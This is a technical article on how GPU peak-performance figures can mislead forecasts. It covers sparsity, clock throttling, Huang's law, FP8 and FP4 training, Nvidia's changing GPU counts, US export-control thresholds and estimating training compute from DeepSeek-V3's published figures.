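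Peak figures for different conditions are easy to mix up. CodeSOTA's *B200* (2026), a page on a hardware comparison site, lists the B200's FP16 peak as 4,500 TFLOP/s, labels that figure dense, and calls the chip 4.5 times as fast as an H200. The correct dense figure, given on SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* page, is 2,250 TFLOP/s, which makes the ratio 2.3. Over the two years from the H100 to the B200, the error raises the apparent growth rate from 51% to 113% a year.

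### Dense and sparse figures

Since the A100, Nvidia's Tensor Cores have been able to skip half the multiplications when zeros follow a pattern called 2:4 sparsity. In each group of four neighbouring values, at least two must be zero. Trained networks don't have this pattern naturally, so developers have to create it:

1. The developer trains the model in the normal way.
2. In each group of four weights, software typically keeps the two largest and sets the other two to zero.
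3. The developer usually trains the model for longer, so that the remaining weights can make up for the missing ones.
4. Software stores the two remaining weights of each group, with a 2-bit label for the position of each.
5. The Tensor Core uses the labels to pick out the two matching inputs, and does two multiply-adds instead of four.

If the weights are 0.9, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.05, and the inputs are 2, 5, 1 and 3, the full sum is 1.85. Keeping only the weights 0.9 and 0.4 gives 2.2, which is about a fifth higher. The extra training in step 3 has to compensate for many such changes.

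The sparse figure counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them. Lockwood notes in *Peak FLOPS* that the GPU doesn't do twice as much arithmetic. The H100 still does at most 989 trillion FP16 operations per second.

Large training runs seldom use 2:4 sparsity, because much of the work doesn't fit the pattern. Training a layer takes three matrix multiplications of equal size. One produces the layer's output, one passes the error back through the weights, and one computes how to change the weights. The first two use the weight matrix, but the second uses it with rows and columns swapped, and a pattern that holds along the rows generally doesn't hold along the columns. The third multiplies inputs by errors, so zeros among the weights don't speed it up.

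If only the first multiplication runs at double speed, the total time falls from 3 units to 2.5, a speedup of 1.2. A stricter pattern that holds in both directions would raise the speedup to at most 1.5. The weights also change during training, so software has to keep choosing which ones to drop, and a wrong choice can make the final model worse.

Nvidia now lists two FP4 figures for Rubin: 50,000 TFLOP/s sparse for inference, which means running a finished model, and 35,000 TFLOP/s dense for training.

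The ratio between those two figures is 1.4, so the usual advice to halve a sparse figure to get the dense one no longer always works. For Rubin, halving gives 25,000 TFLOP/s in dense FP4, which is 29% too low. The B300's FP4 figures are 18,000 TFLOP/s sparse and 13,500 dense, so halving gives a result 33% too low. Halving still works for FP8 and FP16 on the B300.

Including sparse figures makes growth look faster, because chips released before 2020 have none. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that FP16 performance across all the chips they studied grew 62% a year without sparsity and 73% with it.

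### Why GPUs can't hold the boost clock

A GPU has a base clock and a higher boost clock, and Nvidia calculates peak performance from a boost clock. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) gives the H100's base clock as 1,665 MHz, at which its FP16 peak would be 900 TFLOP/s instead of 989.

A GPU can also run below its base clock. In Pedersen and colleagues' test, the H100 averaged 1,352 MHz because full use of the Tensor Cores takes more power than the chip is allowed to draw.

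A faster clock means more operations per second, but each operation uses more energy because the chip needs a higher voltage to switch faster. Energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) measured how voltage depends on clock rate and found that the curve is flat at low clocks and steep near the top. The last few hundred megahertz therefore require much more energy per operation. When the chip reaches its power limit, its control software lowers the clock and voltage until power use is within the limit.

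At that point, the speed of a matrix multiplication depends mainly on how much energy it takes. Liu and colleagues wrote a new program for multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices in 8-bit precision on a B200. It took 0.6% more clock cycles than the best version in Nvidia's library but finished 5.2% sooner, because it moved less data around the chip and so used 5.6% less energy. *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* (Kuruppu, Dangi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect on H100s, where sharing data between SMs left more power for a higher clock speed and raised throughput by up to 3%.

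In Liu and colleagues' tests, the B200 ran 13% to 21% faster in the first few hundred milliseconds after an idle period than it did later. During that time it drew about 1,100 W, above its limit of 1,000 W, and its clock ran at about 1,393 MHz. A benchmark that lasts a quarter of a second can therefore overstate how fast a chip will run over months of use.

Measured speed also depends on the numbers in the matrices. A wire uses energy when it switches between 0 and 1, so a test on matrices full of zeros draws less power and can run at a higher clock than a test on realistic values.

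GPUs can hold or exceed their boost clock on lighter workloads. *Energy efficiency of a GPU-based computing system for High Energy Physics experiments* (2026) reports that most of the GPUs it covers ran 5% to 16% above their listed boost clock while processing particle-collision data, and many drew only 72% to 91% of their rated power. The boost clock reasonably describes how fast a chip can run when power isn't the constraint, but the large matrix multiplications of AI training are close to the worst case for power draw.

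Lockwood reports that Nvidia has rated supercomputers using the clock speed a GPU can sustain at its power limit during the standard ranking test. For the A100, this was 1,305 MHz, lower than its boost clock of 1,410 MHz.

### Measured speeds

The B200 ran 13% to 21% faster at about 1,393 MHz than it did in steady use, so its steady clock was probably about 1,150 to 1,230 MHz. The listed FP16 peak implies a clock of about 1,860 MHz. At its steady clock, the chip would reach only 62% to 66% of its listed peak even with every Tensor Core busy on every clock cycle, compared with 74% for the H100 in Pedersen and colleagues' test.

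The B300's clock speed seems to fall further. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), which describes a program for training language models, reports that the chip's clock dropped from about 1,170 to 960 MHz as the multiplications grew larger. The power limit was active in 99.3% of the readings, and there was no sign of overheating. At 960 MHz, the chip runs at little more than half the clock speed that its listed peak implies.

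These tests used different programs and formats, so the comparison is rough. If the sustained share is falling, listed peaks overstate the improvement between chips as well as the speed of each chip. From the H100 to the B200, the listed FP16 peak rose by a factor of 2.3. The clock rates above suggest that the sustained rate rose by a factor of about 2, from around 730 TFLOP/s to between 1,400 and 1,500 TFLOP/s.

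Software accounts for further losses. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026) compares measured matrix multiplication speeds with listed peaks on the B200, the B300 and a workstation card. FP64 reached at least three quarters of its peak, and most other formats at least half. FP4 on the B300 reached less than a third of its peak with one Nvidia library and about half with another, so switching libraries alone made it more than 1.5 times as fast.

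A higher peak doesn't guarantee a faster chip. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) reports that the B300 produced 24% to 27% less text per second than the B200 with a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model. On some image-recognition networks it was up to 5.6 times slower. It drew only 36% to 53% of its rated power on those networks, so its power limit didn't cause the slowdown. Two servers with identical B300s differed by a factor of 2.1 in how quickly they began to answer because one ran a development version of the serving software, so some of the B300's shortfall may disappear as its software matures.

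All of these results concern single operations or single servers. Whole training runs lose more time to communication and waiting.

### Huang's law

Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, describes rapid growth in the AI performance of the company's chips. According to NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law*, the magazine IEEE Spectrum coined the term. A 2020 Wall Street Journal column, quoted in The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*, made it popular. The column said that performance "more than" doubles every two years, which means it grows at least 41% a year.

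Nvidia later gave much faster growth rates for Huang's Law. In 2023 its chief scientist, Bill Dally, presented a 1,000-fold gain over ten years, or a doubling every year. The largest part, a factor of 16, came from simpler number formats, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing* reports another factor of 2 from sparsity. Dividing by both leaves a 31-fold gain, or 41% a year, the same as the minimum in the 2020 version of the law.

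In 2024 Huang presented a 1,000-fold gain over only eight years. The starting point was the P100 of 2016, at 19 TFLOP/s in FP16, and the end point was Blackwell, at 20,000 TFLOP/s in sparse FP4. Changing one condition at a time gives the following:

| Comparison | Start (TFLOP/s) | End (TFLOP/s) | Gain | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Nvidia presented it | 19 | 20,000 | 1,053 × | 138% |
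| Dense FP4 at the end | 19 | 10,000 | 526 × | 119% |
| Dense FP16 at both ends | 19 | 2,500 | 132 × | 84% |
| Fastest P100 to standard B200, dense FP16 | 21 | 2,250 | 107 × | 79% |
| V100 (2017) to standard B200, dense FP16 | 125 | 2,250 | 18 × | 51% |

Removing sparsity reduces the gain by a factor of 2, and using FP16 throughout reduces it by a further factor of 4, leaving a gain of about 132 times. This result doesn't depend on a rule of thumb, because NVIDIA's Blackwell data sheet (2025) lists 5,000 TFLOP/s for sparse FP16 on the GB200, which is 2,500 without sparsity.

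The fourth row corrects a smaller mismatch. The 19 TFLOP/s figure is for the slower PCIe version of the P100, while the 20,000 figure is for the GB200, whose GPUs may draw up to 1,200 W. The last row starts a year later, which excludes the one-time gain from the introduction of Tensor Cores. A forecaster estimating how fast the next chips will improve in FP16 should probably start nearer 51% than 138%.

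### Training in FP8 and FP4

The best defence of Huang's law is that speedups from lower precision are still useful to GPU buyers. If a model trains equally well in FP8, then a chip that does FP8 twice as fast trains it sooner, and counting only FP16 hides a real improvement. This defence depends on how well models train at low precision.

There is good evidence that models can be trained mostly in FP8. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, this way on 14.8 trillion tokens. It first tried the method on two smaller models, where the training loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed within 0.25% of the loss in BF16 runs.

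DeepSeek found that the Tensor Cores of its H800s, a version of the H100 for export to China, kept only about 14 bits when adding up FP8 products. Its engineers therefore moved the partial sums to the CUDA cores at regular intervals and added them up there in FP32. The FP8 peak doesn't include the time these extra steps take.

FP4 is harder because it can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Blackwell's formats cover a wider range by giving each small block of numbers a shared scale factor. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, uses one 8-bit factor for every 16 numbers, so each number takes up 4.5 bits on average.

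In 2025 Nvidia reported training a 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens with most of its matrix multiplications in FP4. The model scored 62.6% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, about the same as a version trained in FP8. The result is encouraging, but the model was small compared with the leading ones, and Nvidia has a commercial interest because it sells the hardware. FP4 is better established for inference, which is an easier case because rounding errors don't feed into later updates of the weights. SemiAnalysis reports that leading open models now come in FP4 versions about as accurate as their FP8 versions.

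Low-precision training also keeps some work at higher precision, about 15% of the model's layers in Nvidia's experiment. On Rubin, FP4 is 8.75 times as fast as FP16. If 15% of the arithmetic stays in FP16 and the rest moves to FP4, the whole computation runs about 4 times as fast as it would in FP16 alone, and the FP16 part takes three fifths of the time. So even where FP4 training works, the ratio between the two peak figures overstates the benefit.

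One way to compare formats is total processing performance, a measure in United States export rules that multiplies a chip's dense operations per second by the number of bits. The B200 scores 36,000 in FP16, FP8 and FP4. Rubin scores 64,000 in FP16 and 140,000 in FP8 or FP4, so its speedup at lower precision is larger than the reduction in bits alone would explain.

The choice of number format therefore matters more for forecasts than it used to. From the B200 to Rubin, dense performance rises by a factor of 1.8 in FP16 and 3.9 in FP8. The FP8 figure is the better guide for a developer who already trains in FP8. A developer who also switches from FP16 to FP8 when moving to Rubin gets 7.8 times the peak rate, but switching on the B200 would already have doubled it, and the developer can make that switch only once.

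The number of bits can't keep falling. Nvidia's fastest floating-point format for training went from 32 bits to 16 in 2016, to 8 in 2022 and to 4 in 2024. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider further reductions implausible for both physical and functional reasons. Two more halvings would leave a single bit, which can distinguish only two values. The scale factors, which take up an eighth as much space as the numbers at 4 bits, would take up half as much at 1 bit. Formats and sparsity together contributed an eightfold gain between 2016 and 2024, and repeating it would require training with 1-bit numbers and another doubling from sparsity.

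## What counts as one GPU

The B200's peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s is the combined speed of two processor chips, and Nvidia mostly sells B200s on boards of eight. Anyone who multiplies a number of GPUs by a peak figure has to know whether that number counts chips, B200s or boards. Nvidia has changed what it counts as one GPU twice since early 2025.

### From die to rack

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. A package holds one or more dies and their memory stacks on a common base. Packages sit on a board, which powers them and connects them to the rest of the machine. The board can be a card or module with one package, or a large baseboard with eight. A server is a complete computer with GPUs, ordinary processors (CPUs) and network connections. A rack is a cabinet of servers.

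| Level | Blackwell example | Dies | Dense FP16 (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | Half of a B200 | 1 | 1,125 |
| Package | B200 | 2 | 2,250 |
| Board or server | Eight B200s | 16 | 18,000 |
| Rack | GB200 NVL72 | 144 | 180,000 |

The choice of level doesn't affect total computing power, as long as the count and the peak figure use the same one. A thousand packages at 2,250 TFLOP/s each have the same total as two thousand dies at 1,125. Mistakes happen when the count comes from one document and the peak from another that uses a different level.

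### The K80 and the B200

The K80, which Nvidia released in 2014, put two Kepler chips on one card. The card had 24 GB of memory and a peak of 8.7 TFLOP/s in FP32, 1.7 times that of the previous year's K40. But each chip had only 12 GB of its own memory and a peak of about 4.4 TFLOP/s, 13% less than the K40's.

Whether two dies work as one GPU depends largely on the link between them. The K80's two chips exchanged data through a PCIe switch at about 16 GB/s in each direction. Each chip could read its own memory at 240 GB/s, so fetching data from the other chip's memory was about fifteen times slower. Software listed the card as two GPUs, and programmers had to divide the work between them.

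The link between the B200's two dies carries 10 TB/s. Even if that figure is the total for both directions, each die can fetch data from the other at 5 TB/s, which is more than the 4 TB/s that the other die's memory can supply. The link therefore doesn't limit the two dies as the K80's link did, so it is reasonable to call the B200 one GPU.

Del Sozzo and colleagues count the K80 and each Blackwell chip as one GPU. This is generous to the K80, but it hardly affects their trend because the card falls near the middle of the period. The Blackwell chips affect the slope more because they come at the end. From the C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025, peak performance grew 63% a year per package and 57% a year per die (using FP32 for the C870).

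Over the two years from the H100 to the B200, the choice of unit matters much more:

| FP16 peak per | H100 SXM | B200 | Gain | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package (TFLOP/s) | 989 | 2,250 | 2.27 × | 51% |
| Watt (TFLOP/s) | 1.41 | 2.25 | 1.59 × | 26% |
| Die (TFLOP/s) | 989 | 1,125 | 1.14 × | 7% |
| Billion transistors (TFLOP/s) | 12.4 | 10.8 | 0.87 × | −6% |

The last row slightly understates the B200's improvement, since some of its transistors support FP4, which the H100 lacks. The row for watts probably overstates it. Under full load, the H100 seems to sustain about 730 TFLOP/s and the B200 about 1,400 to 1,500, so the B200 delivers 1.3 to 1.4 times as much per rated watt.

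Which row to use depends on what is in short supply. For a data centre with a fixed power connection, the gain per watt is the relevant row. If chip factories can't make enough silicon, the gain per die is a better guide, because every B200 uses two large dies.

### What the number in NVL72 counts

Nvidia names its rack systems after the number of GPUs they connect with NVLink. The GB200 NVL72, announced in 2024, has 72 Blackwell packages, so each package counts as one GPU in its name.

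In March 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced that from Rubin onwards the number in the company's rack names would count dies. "Blackwell was named wrong," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027*, because each Blackwell GPU is two dies and the rack should have had 144 in its name. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU* reports that he apologised on stage for the confusion.

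Nvidia therefore named the first Rubin rack the Vera Rubin NVL144, although it had 72 packages in much the same rack design as before. SemiAnalysis predicted that this would be "a constant point of clarification". HotHardware's *Here's NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin AI Superchip* reports that Nvidia was still counting dies when it showed the hardware in Washington that autumn.

Nvidia then went back to counting packages, and in January 2026 it presented the same rack as the Vera Rubin NVL72. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration*, counting dies had apparently made the name too different from the older ones.

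The name NVL144 has since been used with a different meaning. Nvidia plans a larger rack, Kyber, for Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin. In 2025 it called this system NVL576, counting the four dies in each of its 144 packages. ServerNews' *NVIDIA откладывает выпуск стоек Kyber на год и отказывается от архитектуры NVL72×2* (2026), a Russian report from July, calls it Kyber NVL144 and says it joins 144 Rubin Ultra accelerators.

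| Rack name | When Nvidia used it | Packages | Dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | From 2024 | 72 | 144 |
| Vera Rubin NVL144 | 2025 | 72 | 144 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | From January 2026 | 72 | 144 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 2025 | 144 | 576 |
| Kyber NVL144 | 2026 | 144 | 576 as first planned |

ServerNews also reports that Kyber is delayed by about a year, to 2028. Nvidia responded that "our roadmap is intact", but *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) points out that Huang didn't address the rumour directly. The rack's name could easily change again before it ships.

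Mixing up these names can double an estimate. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia's Ian Buck said that the company ships more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month. The Korean report *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) converts this to 72,000 GPUs. At 4,000 TFLOP/s each, their combined FP16 peak is 2.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s. A forecaster who remembers the rack as NVL144 would multiply 144,000 GPUs by the same 4,000 TFLOP/s and get 5.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

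The same Korean report lists eight HBM stacks per Rubin GPU and 576 per rack. That works out to 72 GPUs per rack, so "GPU" must mean a package in that report.

Nvidia's link speeds have a similar problem. SemiAnalysis notes that the 1.8 TB/s quoted for Blackwell's NVLink is the sum of 900 GB/s sent and 900 GB/s received, while the networking industry normally quotes one direction. Someone comparing NVLink with another company's network could therefore overstate NVLink's advantage by a factor of two.

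### Several products called H100

Every H100 has a single processor die, so counting dies gives the same total as counting packages. But the H100 name covers products with quite different specifications.

| | H100 SXM | H100 PCIe | H100 NVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense FP16 (TFLOP/s) | 989 | 756 | 835 |
| SMs | 132 | 114 | 132 |
| CUDA cores | 16,896 | 14,592 | 16,896 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 80 | 94 |
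| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 2.04 | 3.9 |
| NVLink (GB/s) | 900 | 600, optional | 600 |
| Power (W) | 700 | 350 | 350–400 |
| FP16 per watt (TFLOP/s) | 1.41 | 2.16 | 2.1–2.4 |

The SXM module's 31% lead over the PCIe card in FP16 comes from 16% more active SMs and a 13% higher Tensor Core clock. The PCIe card's memory is also much slower because it uses an older type of HBM. HMC Tech's database page *NVIDIA H100 Full Specs* has a title that suggests a single product and lists only the PCIe card's figures.

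The PCIe card has half the power rating of the SXM module but about three quarters of its peak performance, so its listed performance per watt is 53% higher. The B200's performance per watt is 59% higher than the SXM module's but only 4% higher than the card's. A study that switches from cards to modules partway through will therefore find less progress in efficiency than one that uses modules throughout. The card's listed efficiency is probably more optimistic than the module's, though, because 350 W leaves little room to sustain the clock rate that its peak assumes.

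The H100 NVL can also be miscounted, because NVL here refers to two cards joined by an NVLink bridge. *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series* lists the pair with 188 GB of memory and 2 × 400 W of power. A table could record the H100 NVL with 94 GB or 188 GB, but one GPU has only 94 GB.

Memory can also change while the name stays the same. The V100 came with 16 GB in 2017 and 32 GB in 2018. Del Sozzo and colleagues' list of leading chips includes an H100 SXM with 80 GB for 2022 and another with 94 GB for 2023. A table with one row per name must omit one version of each chip.

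None of these products uses the full H100 design, GH100, which has 144 SMs and 18,432 CUDA cores. It also has six memory stacks, according to Wccftech, one more than the 80 GB SXM version uses. Nvidia sorts the finished dies by how many SMs work. According to Spheron, a cloud provider, a die that can't run 132 SMs reliably can still become a PCIe card with 114.

It is easy to copy the wrong core count into a specification table, because Nvidia's documents describe the full design alongside the products. Multiplying the full design's 18,432 cores by two operations per cycle and the SXM module's 1.98 GHz clock gives an FP32 peak of 73 TFLOP/s, 9% more than the correct 67. The same mistake makes the PCIe card's figure 26% too high.

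When a developer says only that it trained on H100s, the SXM module is usually the best guess, because large training runs split a model over many GPUs and the SXM version has the fastest links between them. The guess is much less reliable for a small cluster or a server that only runs finished models.

### Export versions and total processing performance

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with versions that stayed just within the limits. These chips are similar to the originals in some specifications and far worse in others, so no single specification can be used to rank them correctly.

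| GPU | Dense FP16 (TFLOP/s) | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | NVLink (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2.04 | 600 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 2.04 | 400 |
| H100 SXM | 989 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 900 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,832 | 4.8 | 900 |

Total processing performance (TPP), the measure in the American rules, is the dense peak in TFLOP/s times the number of bits in the number format. If a chip supports several formats, its TPP is the highest result. For the H200, Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* multiplies the unrounded FP16 peak of 989.5 TFLOP/s by 16 to get 15,832, which is also the result for FP8.

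The 2022 rule applied only to chips with both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a link speed of at least 600 GB/s, adding both directions. The A100 met both conditions, with a TPP only 4% above the limit. Nvidia made the A800 by cutting the A100's link speed to 400 GB/s without changing its peak FP16 performance. The H800 had the same link speed as the A800 and much lower FP64 performance, which matters little for AI.

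A forecaster who looked only at FP16 would have missed the effect of the 2022 rule. The H800's slower link affects training, but how much depends on the software. DeepSeek, for example, designed its training around the chip's limits.

In 2023 the United States tightened the rule, and the A800 and H800 became illegal to export to China as well. The version of January 2025 covers chips regardless of link speed. It also limits performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. The density limit stops manufacturers from evading the rule by selling the same technology in smaller pieces.

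The H20 falls just under these limits. One starts at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20 has 2,368. Another covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 uses the same 814 mm² die as the H100, with many more of its SMs switched off, so its density is 2.9.

The H20's peak FP16 performance is less than a sixth of the H100's, about what one would expect from a chip released between 2017 and 2020. This makes it a poor chip for training. But its memory bandwidth is 19% higher, so it can generate text for a single user faster than the H100. For the 7-billion-weight model in the earlier example, bandwidth limits an H100 to 239 tokens per second in a single conversation and an H20 to 286.

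Del Sozzo and colleagues used TPP to estimate how far behind the rules leave Chinese buyers. They divided the TPP of the best chip on sale in the United States by that of the best chip Nvidia could export. Under the 2025 rule, the ratio was 23.6. It fell to 3.54 when the US government agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in return for 25% of the sales. The ratio had also been 3.54 under the 2022 rule, because the H800 has the same TPP as the H200.

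These ratios use the B300's FP4 peak of 14,000 TFLOP/s, which gives it a TPP of 56,000. Dividing that by 2,368 and 15,832 reproduces both ratios. Using the B300's FP8 peak of 4,500 TFLOP/s instead gives a TPP of 36,000 and lowers the ratios to 15.2 and 2.3. The memory bandwidth ratios are 2.0 and 1.7.

23.6 is the right figure for a developer who can do nearly all the work in FP4. For the better-established practice of training in FP8 or FP16, 15.2 is closer. Del Sozzo and colleagues find a 5.16-fold gap in TPP per dollar of purchase price between the B300 and the H20, and a 2.57-fold gap between the B300 and the H200.

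The comparison is also out of date. Rubin's TPP of 140,000 is 8.8 times the H200's and 59 times the H20's. If the H200 remains the best chip Nvidia can export, the gap will widen with each new generation.

### The rules in late 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, put the H200 decision into a regulation on 15 January 2026. The regulation, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), allows case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Applications for faster chips still face a presumption of denial. Exporters must also have each shipment tested in the United States, and sales of a product to China can't exceed half of its sales to American users.

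AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,800 by Introl's calculation, just below the limit. A B200, at 36,000, is well above it. Each of the B200's two dies alone would have a TPP of 18,000 and 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, which is within both limits. A per-chip limit therefore gives manufacturers some reason to care what counts as one chip, although Nvidia couldn't simply release a single-die version for China, because the rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when it appeared.

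An export licence doesn't mean that chips reach China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes records of Nvidia and AMD licences from December 2025 to May 2026. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", so adding all 879,000 chips to an estimate of Chinese computing power would be a mistake. Some did arrive later. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter it reported in November 2026, but has since stopped shipping them. The gap of 3.54 therefore reflects what the January rule allowed, and the gap for a Chinese company trying to buy new Nvidia chips today may be larger.

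Chinese companies can also rent GPUs in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a further rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts this. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres, wherever they are, that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. It also requires a licence for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies there, and formally withdraws the worldwide licensing system of January 2025, which the government never enforced. The chip category defined by the TPP limits remains in use.

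The new threshold is 12 million TPP per data centre or group of linked data centres (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). That is about 760 H100s, 330 B200s or 86 Rubin GPUs. One Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has a TPP of about 10.1 million, so a data centre could rent one rack to Chinese customers without reaching the threshold, but two racks would exceed it.

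Because this threshold adds up computing power, the total is the same whether a regulator counts the rack as 72 packages or 144 dies. The total does depend on the number format. If only FP16 counted, the Rubin rack would have a TPP of 4.6 million, and the data centre could rent out two racks.

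## Estimating a training run from GPU specifications

Multiplying the number of GPUs by the appropriate peak performance figure gives a cluster's peak computing power. Estimating the total compute used in a training run also requires the run's length and the share of peak performance it achieved. Developers sometimes publish the length but less often the share, so outsiders usually have to guess the share. A second method counts the arithmetic the model requires, so it needs neither number. When both methods are possible, each can be used to check the other.

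### The two formulas

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

Training compute = number of GPUs × time × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Utilisation here means model FLOP utilisation (MFU). *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines it as tokens processed per second, times the operations the model needs per token, divided by the peak rate. Monitoring software also reports "GPU utilisation", but this is the share of time the GPU is doing anything at all. A GPU that keeps waiting for its memory can therefore show full utilisation in that software while its MFU is low.

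Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* uses Image GPT, an OpenAI model from 2020, as an example. OpenAI disclosed only that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train, so Epoch AI assumed FP16 arithmetic, with a peak of 125 TFLOP/s, and 30% utilisation. Multiplying 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds per day, 125 TFLOP/s and 0.3 gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

The counting method uses the model and its data:

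Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's learned weights. Processing one token takes 2 operations per weight. The backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, takes two more matrix multiplications of the same size, adding 4 operations per weight for a total of 6. Updating the weights adds little computation because it happens only once per batch.

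The 6 in the formula is an approximation. The formula counts weights that only store a list of numbers for each word in the vocabulary, although looking up a list takes no arithmetic. It also leaves out the operations that attention layers use to compare each token with earlier ones. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) adjusts for both in a model with 8.0 billion weights that processes 8,192 tokens at a time. It gets 57.9 billion operations per token, while the simple formula gives 48.2 billion, or 17% less. The gap grows with the length of the text.

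Mixture-of-experts models can cause a larger error. They contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token, so only the weights in use count in the formula. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token, so using the total would make the result 18 times too high.

In *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, Epoch AI prefers counting operations whenever a developer has published enough detail, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilisation. The hardware method is useful when a developer discloses its GPUs and training time but not its data. Developers also use it, and can measure utilisation themselves. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports roughly 235,000 A100-hours of pre-training at 21% of the 312 TFLOP/s peak, which comes to 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP. For a few models where both methods were possible,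 Epoch AI found that the two estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published the inputs to both formulas for its V3 model, released in December 2024. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, the company trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, the export version of the H100. Each trillion tokens took about 180,000 GPU-hours, so pre-training, the main stage of learning from text, took about 2.66 million GPU-hours.

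1. The count is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
2. The GPU time is 2.66 million hours × 3,600 = 9.6 × 10^9 seconds.
3. Dividing the first by the second gives an average of 343 TFLOP/s per GPU.
4. That is 35% of the H800's dense BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s, or 17% of its dense FP8 peak of 1,979.

DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in FP8, so 17% is arguably the better measure of how well it used the hardware. Either percentage gives the right total if it is used with the peak it was calculated from. Typical utilisation figures usually refer to the 16-bit peak, so multiplying them by a different peak can give the wrong total. The table shows the hardware method's results for DeepSeek-V3 at 40% utilisation, the middle of the 30–50% range that Epoch AI considers typical for large runs.

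| Peak used | TFLOP/s | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate divided by count |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, PCIe card | 756 | 2.9 × 10^24 | 0.88 |
| BF16, SXM module | 989 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 1.15 |
| FP8, SXM module | 1,979 | 7.6 × 10^24 | 2.3 |
| FP8 with sparsity, SXM module | 3,958 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 4.6 |

The last error would have had legal consequences, because the sparse figure wrongly puts DeepSeek-V3 above 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes both estimation methods. According to a law firm's summary, WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), providers may use either method if the result is accurate to within 30%. Only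 the estimates in the first two rows meet that standard.

Experts also get the peak wrong. Epoch AI assumed that DeepSeek's H800s were PCIe cards, with an FP8 peak of about 1,500 TFLOP/s, and estimated utilisation at 23%. DeepSeek's engineers later described the chips as the SXM version in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). The SXM peak gives a utilisation of 17%. The mistake didn't affect the training compute estimate of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which came from counting operations.

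*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports 385 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 39% of the BF16 peak, which is higher than the 35% estimated from GPU-hours. The paper gives a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day. At 6 operations per weight for each token, that speed equals 342 TFLOP/s, almost exactly the average from the GPU-hours. The difference in utilisation therefore comes from how operations are counted, because DeepSeek also included attention. The paper gives another figure of 432 TFLOP/s, or 44%, which counts every pair of tokens in a text, although each token only needs to be compared with those before it.

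The match between the two speeds also suggests that the 2.66 million hours include almost no lost time. DeepSeek may have had an unusually smooth run, or it may have calculated the total from its normal speed and the number of tokens. The second explanation seems more likely because the total is exactly 14.8 times 180,000.

### Beam, a run from 2026

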